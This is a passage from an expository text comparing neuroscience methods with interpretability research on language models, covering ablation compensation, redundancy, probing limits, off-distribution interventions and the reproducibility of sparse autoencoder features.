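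A null result from removing part of a network needs as much care as one from inactivating a brain area. After researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. The paper on the carry experiment acknowledges that this could partly explain why accuracy fell only slightly. A monkey can recover over hundreds of trials, but a network with fixed weights can't learn during the test, so it must compensate within a single pass through its layers. Researchers can observe this compensation by recording the later layers. They can also block it by holding the later components at the activity they had before the removal, which leaves only the direct effect on the output.

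Hu and colleagues take an example of redundancy from Nuo Li and colleagues (2016), who studied a frontal area of the mouse cortex whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. After the researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. After they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Apparently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who removed parts of an artificial network one at a time could easily overlook similar redundancy.

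### How brains and artificial networks differ

Geiger and colleagues ask what neuroscience would be like if researchers could record and change anything in a brain. They note that researchers can already come close to this with artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A sample of neurons, or averages over many | Every unit |
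| Repeated inputs | Responses vary | The same input normally gives the same activity |
| Reader | Mostly unknown connections and weights | Known operations and weights |
| Intervention | Often imprecise, with effects on other areas | An exact change to any unit or direction |
| Comparison | Other animals | Copies, and networks trained from other random weights |

With this access, a probe can't fail to decode a variable because the researcher recorded the wrong neurons or because a scanner averaged them together. It can still fail because the variable is in another format or another layer, or because the researcher had too few examples to fit the probe.

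But complete recordings don't make a successful probe more convincing. A layer often has more units than an experiment has conditions, so the problem of arbitrary groupings remains. The trivialisation result also holds even when a researcher knows every weight in the network.

Exact interventions also have a drawback, because they can put the network in a state that no real input produces. In the example with the man and the woman, the swap left the gender unit at 0, although every sentence sets it to 1 or −1. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. Researchers can measure how far the altered activity is from the activity that real inputs produce, which is much harder to do in a brain. But this check won't detect every parasite feature. As Sutter and colleagues point out, a swap may produce activity that does occur normally, but with different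 inputs.

Interpretability researchers have another advantage, which is that they can repeat training and check which results recur. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features. When researchers trained the autoencoders several times from different random weights, individual features often changed, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. An explanation in terms of a subspace may therefore be more reliable than one that depends on a particular feature.

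To help choose an alignment map, researchers could apply Thobani and colleagues' comparison between animals to networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and allow the map no more flexibility than those networks need to match each other. This would give the limit on flexibility an empirical basis. The limit would still have to agree with what the later layers can read, since two networks can share a pattern of activity that neither uses.
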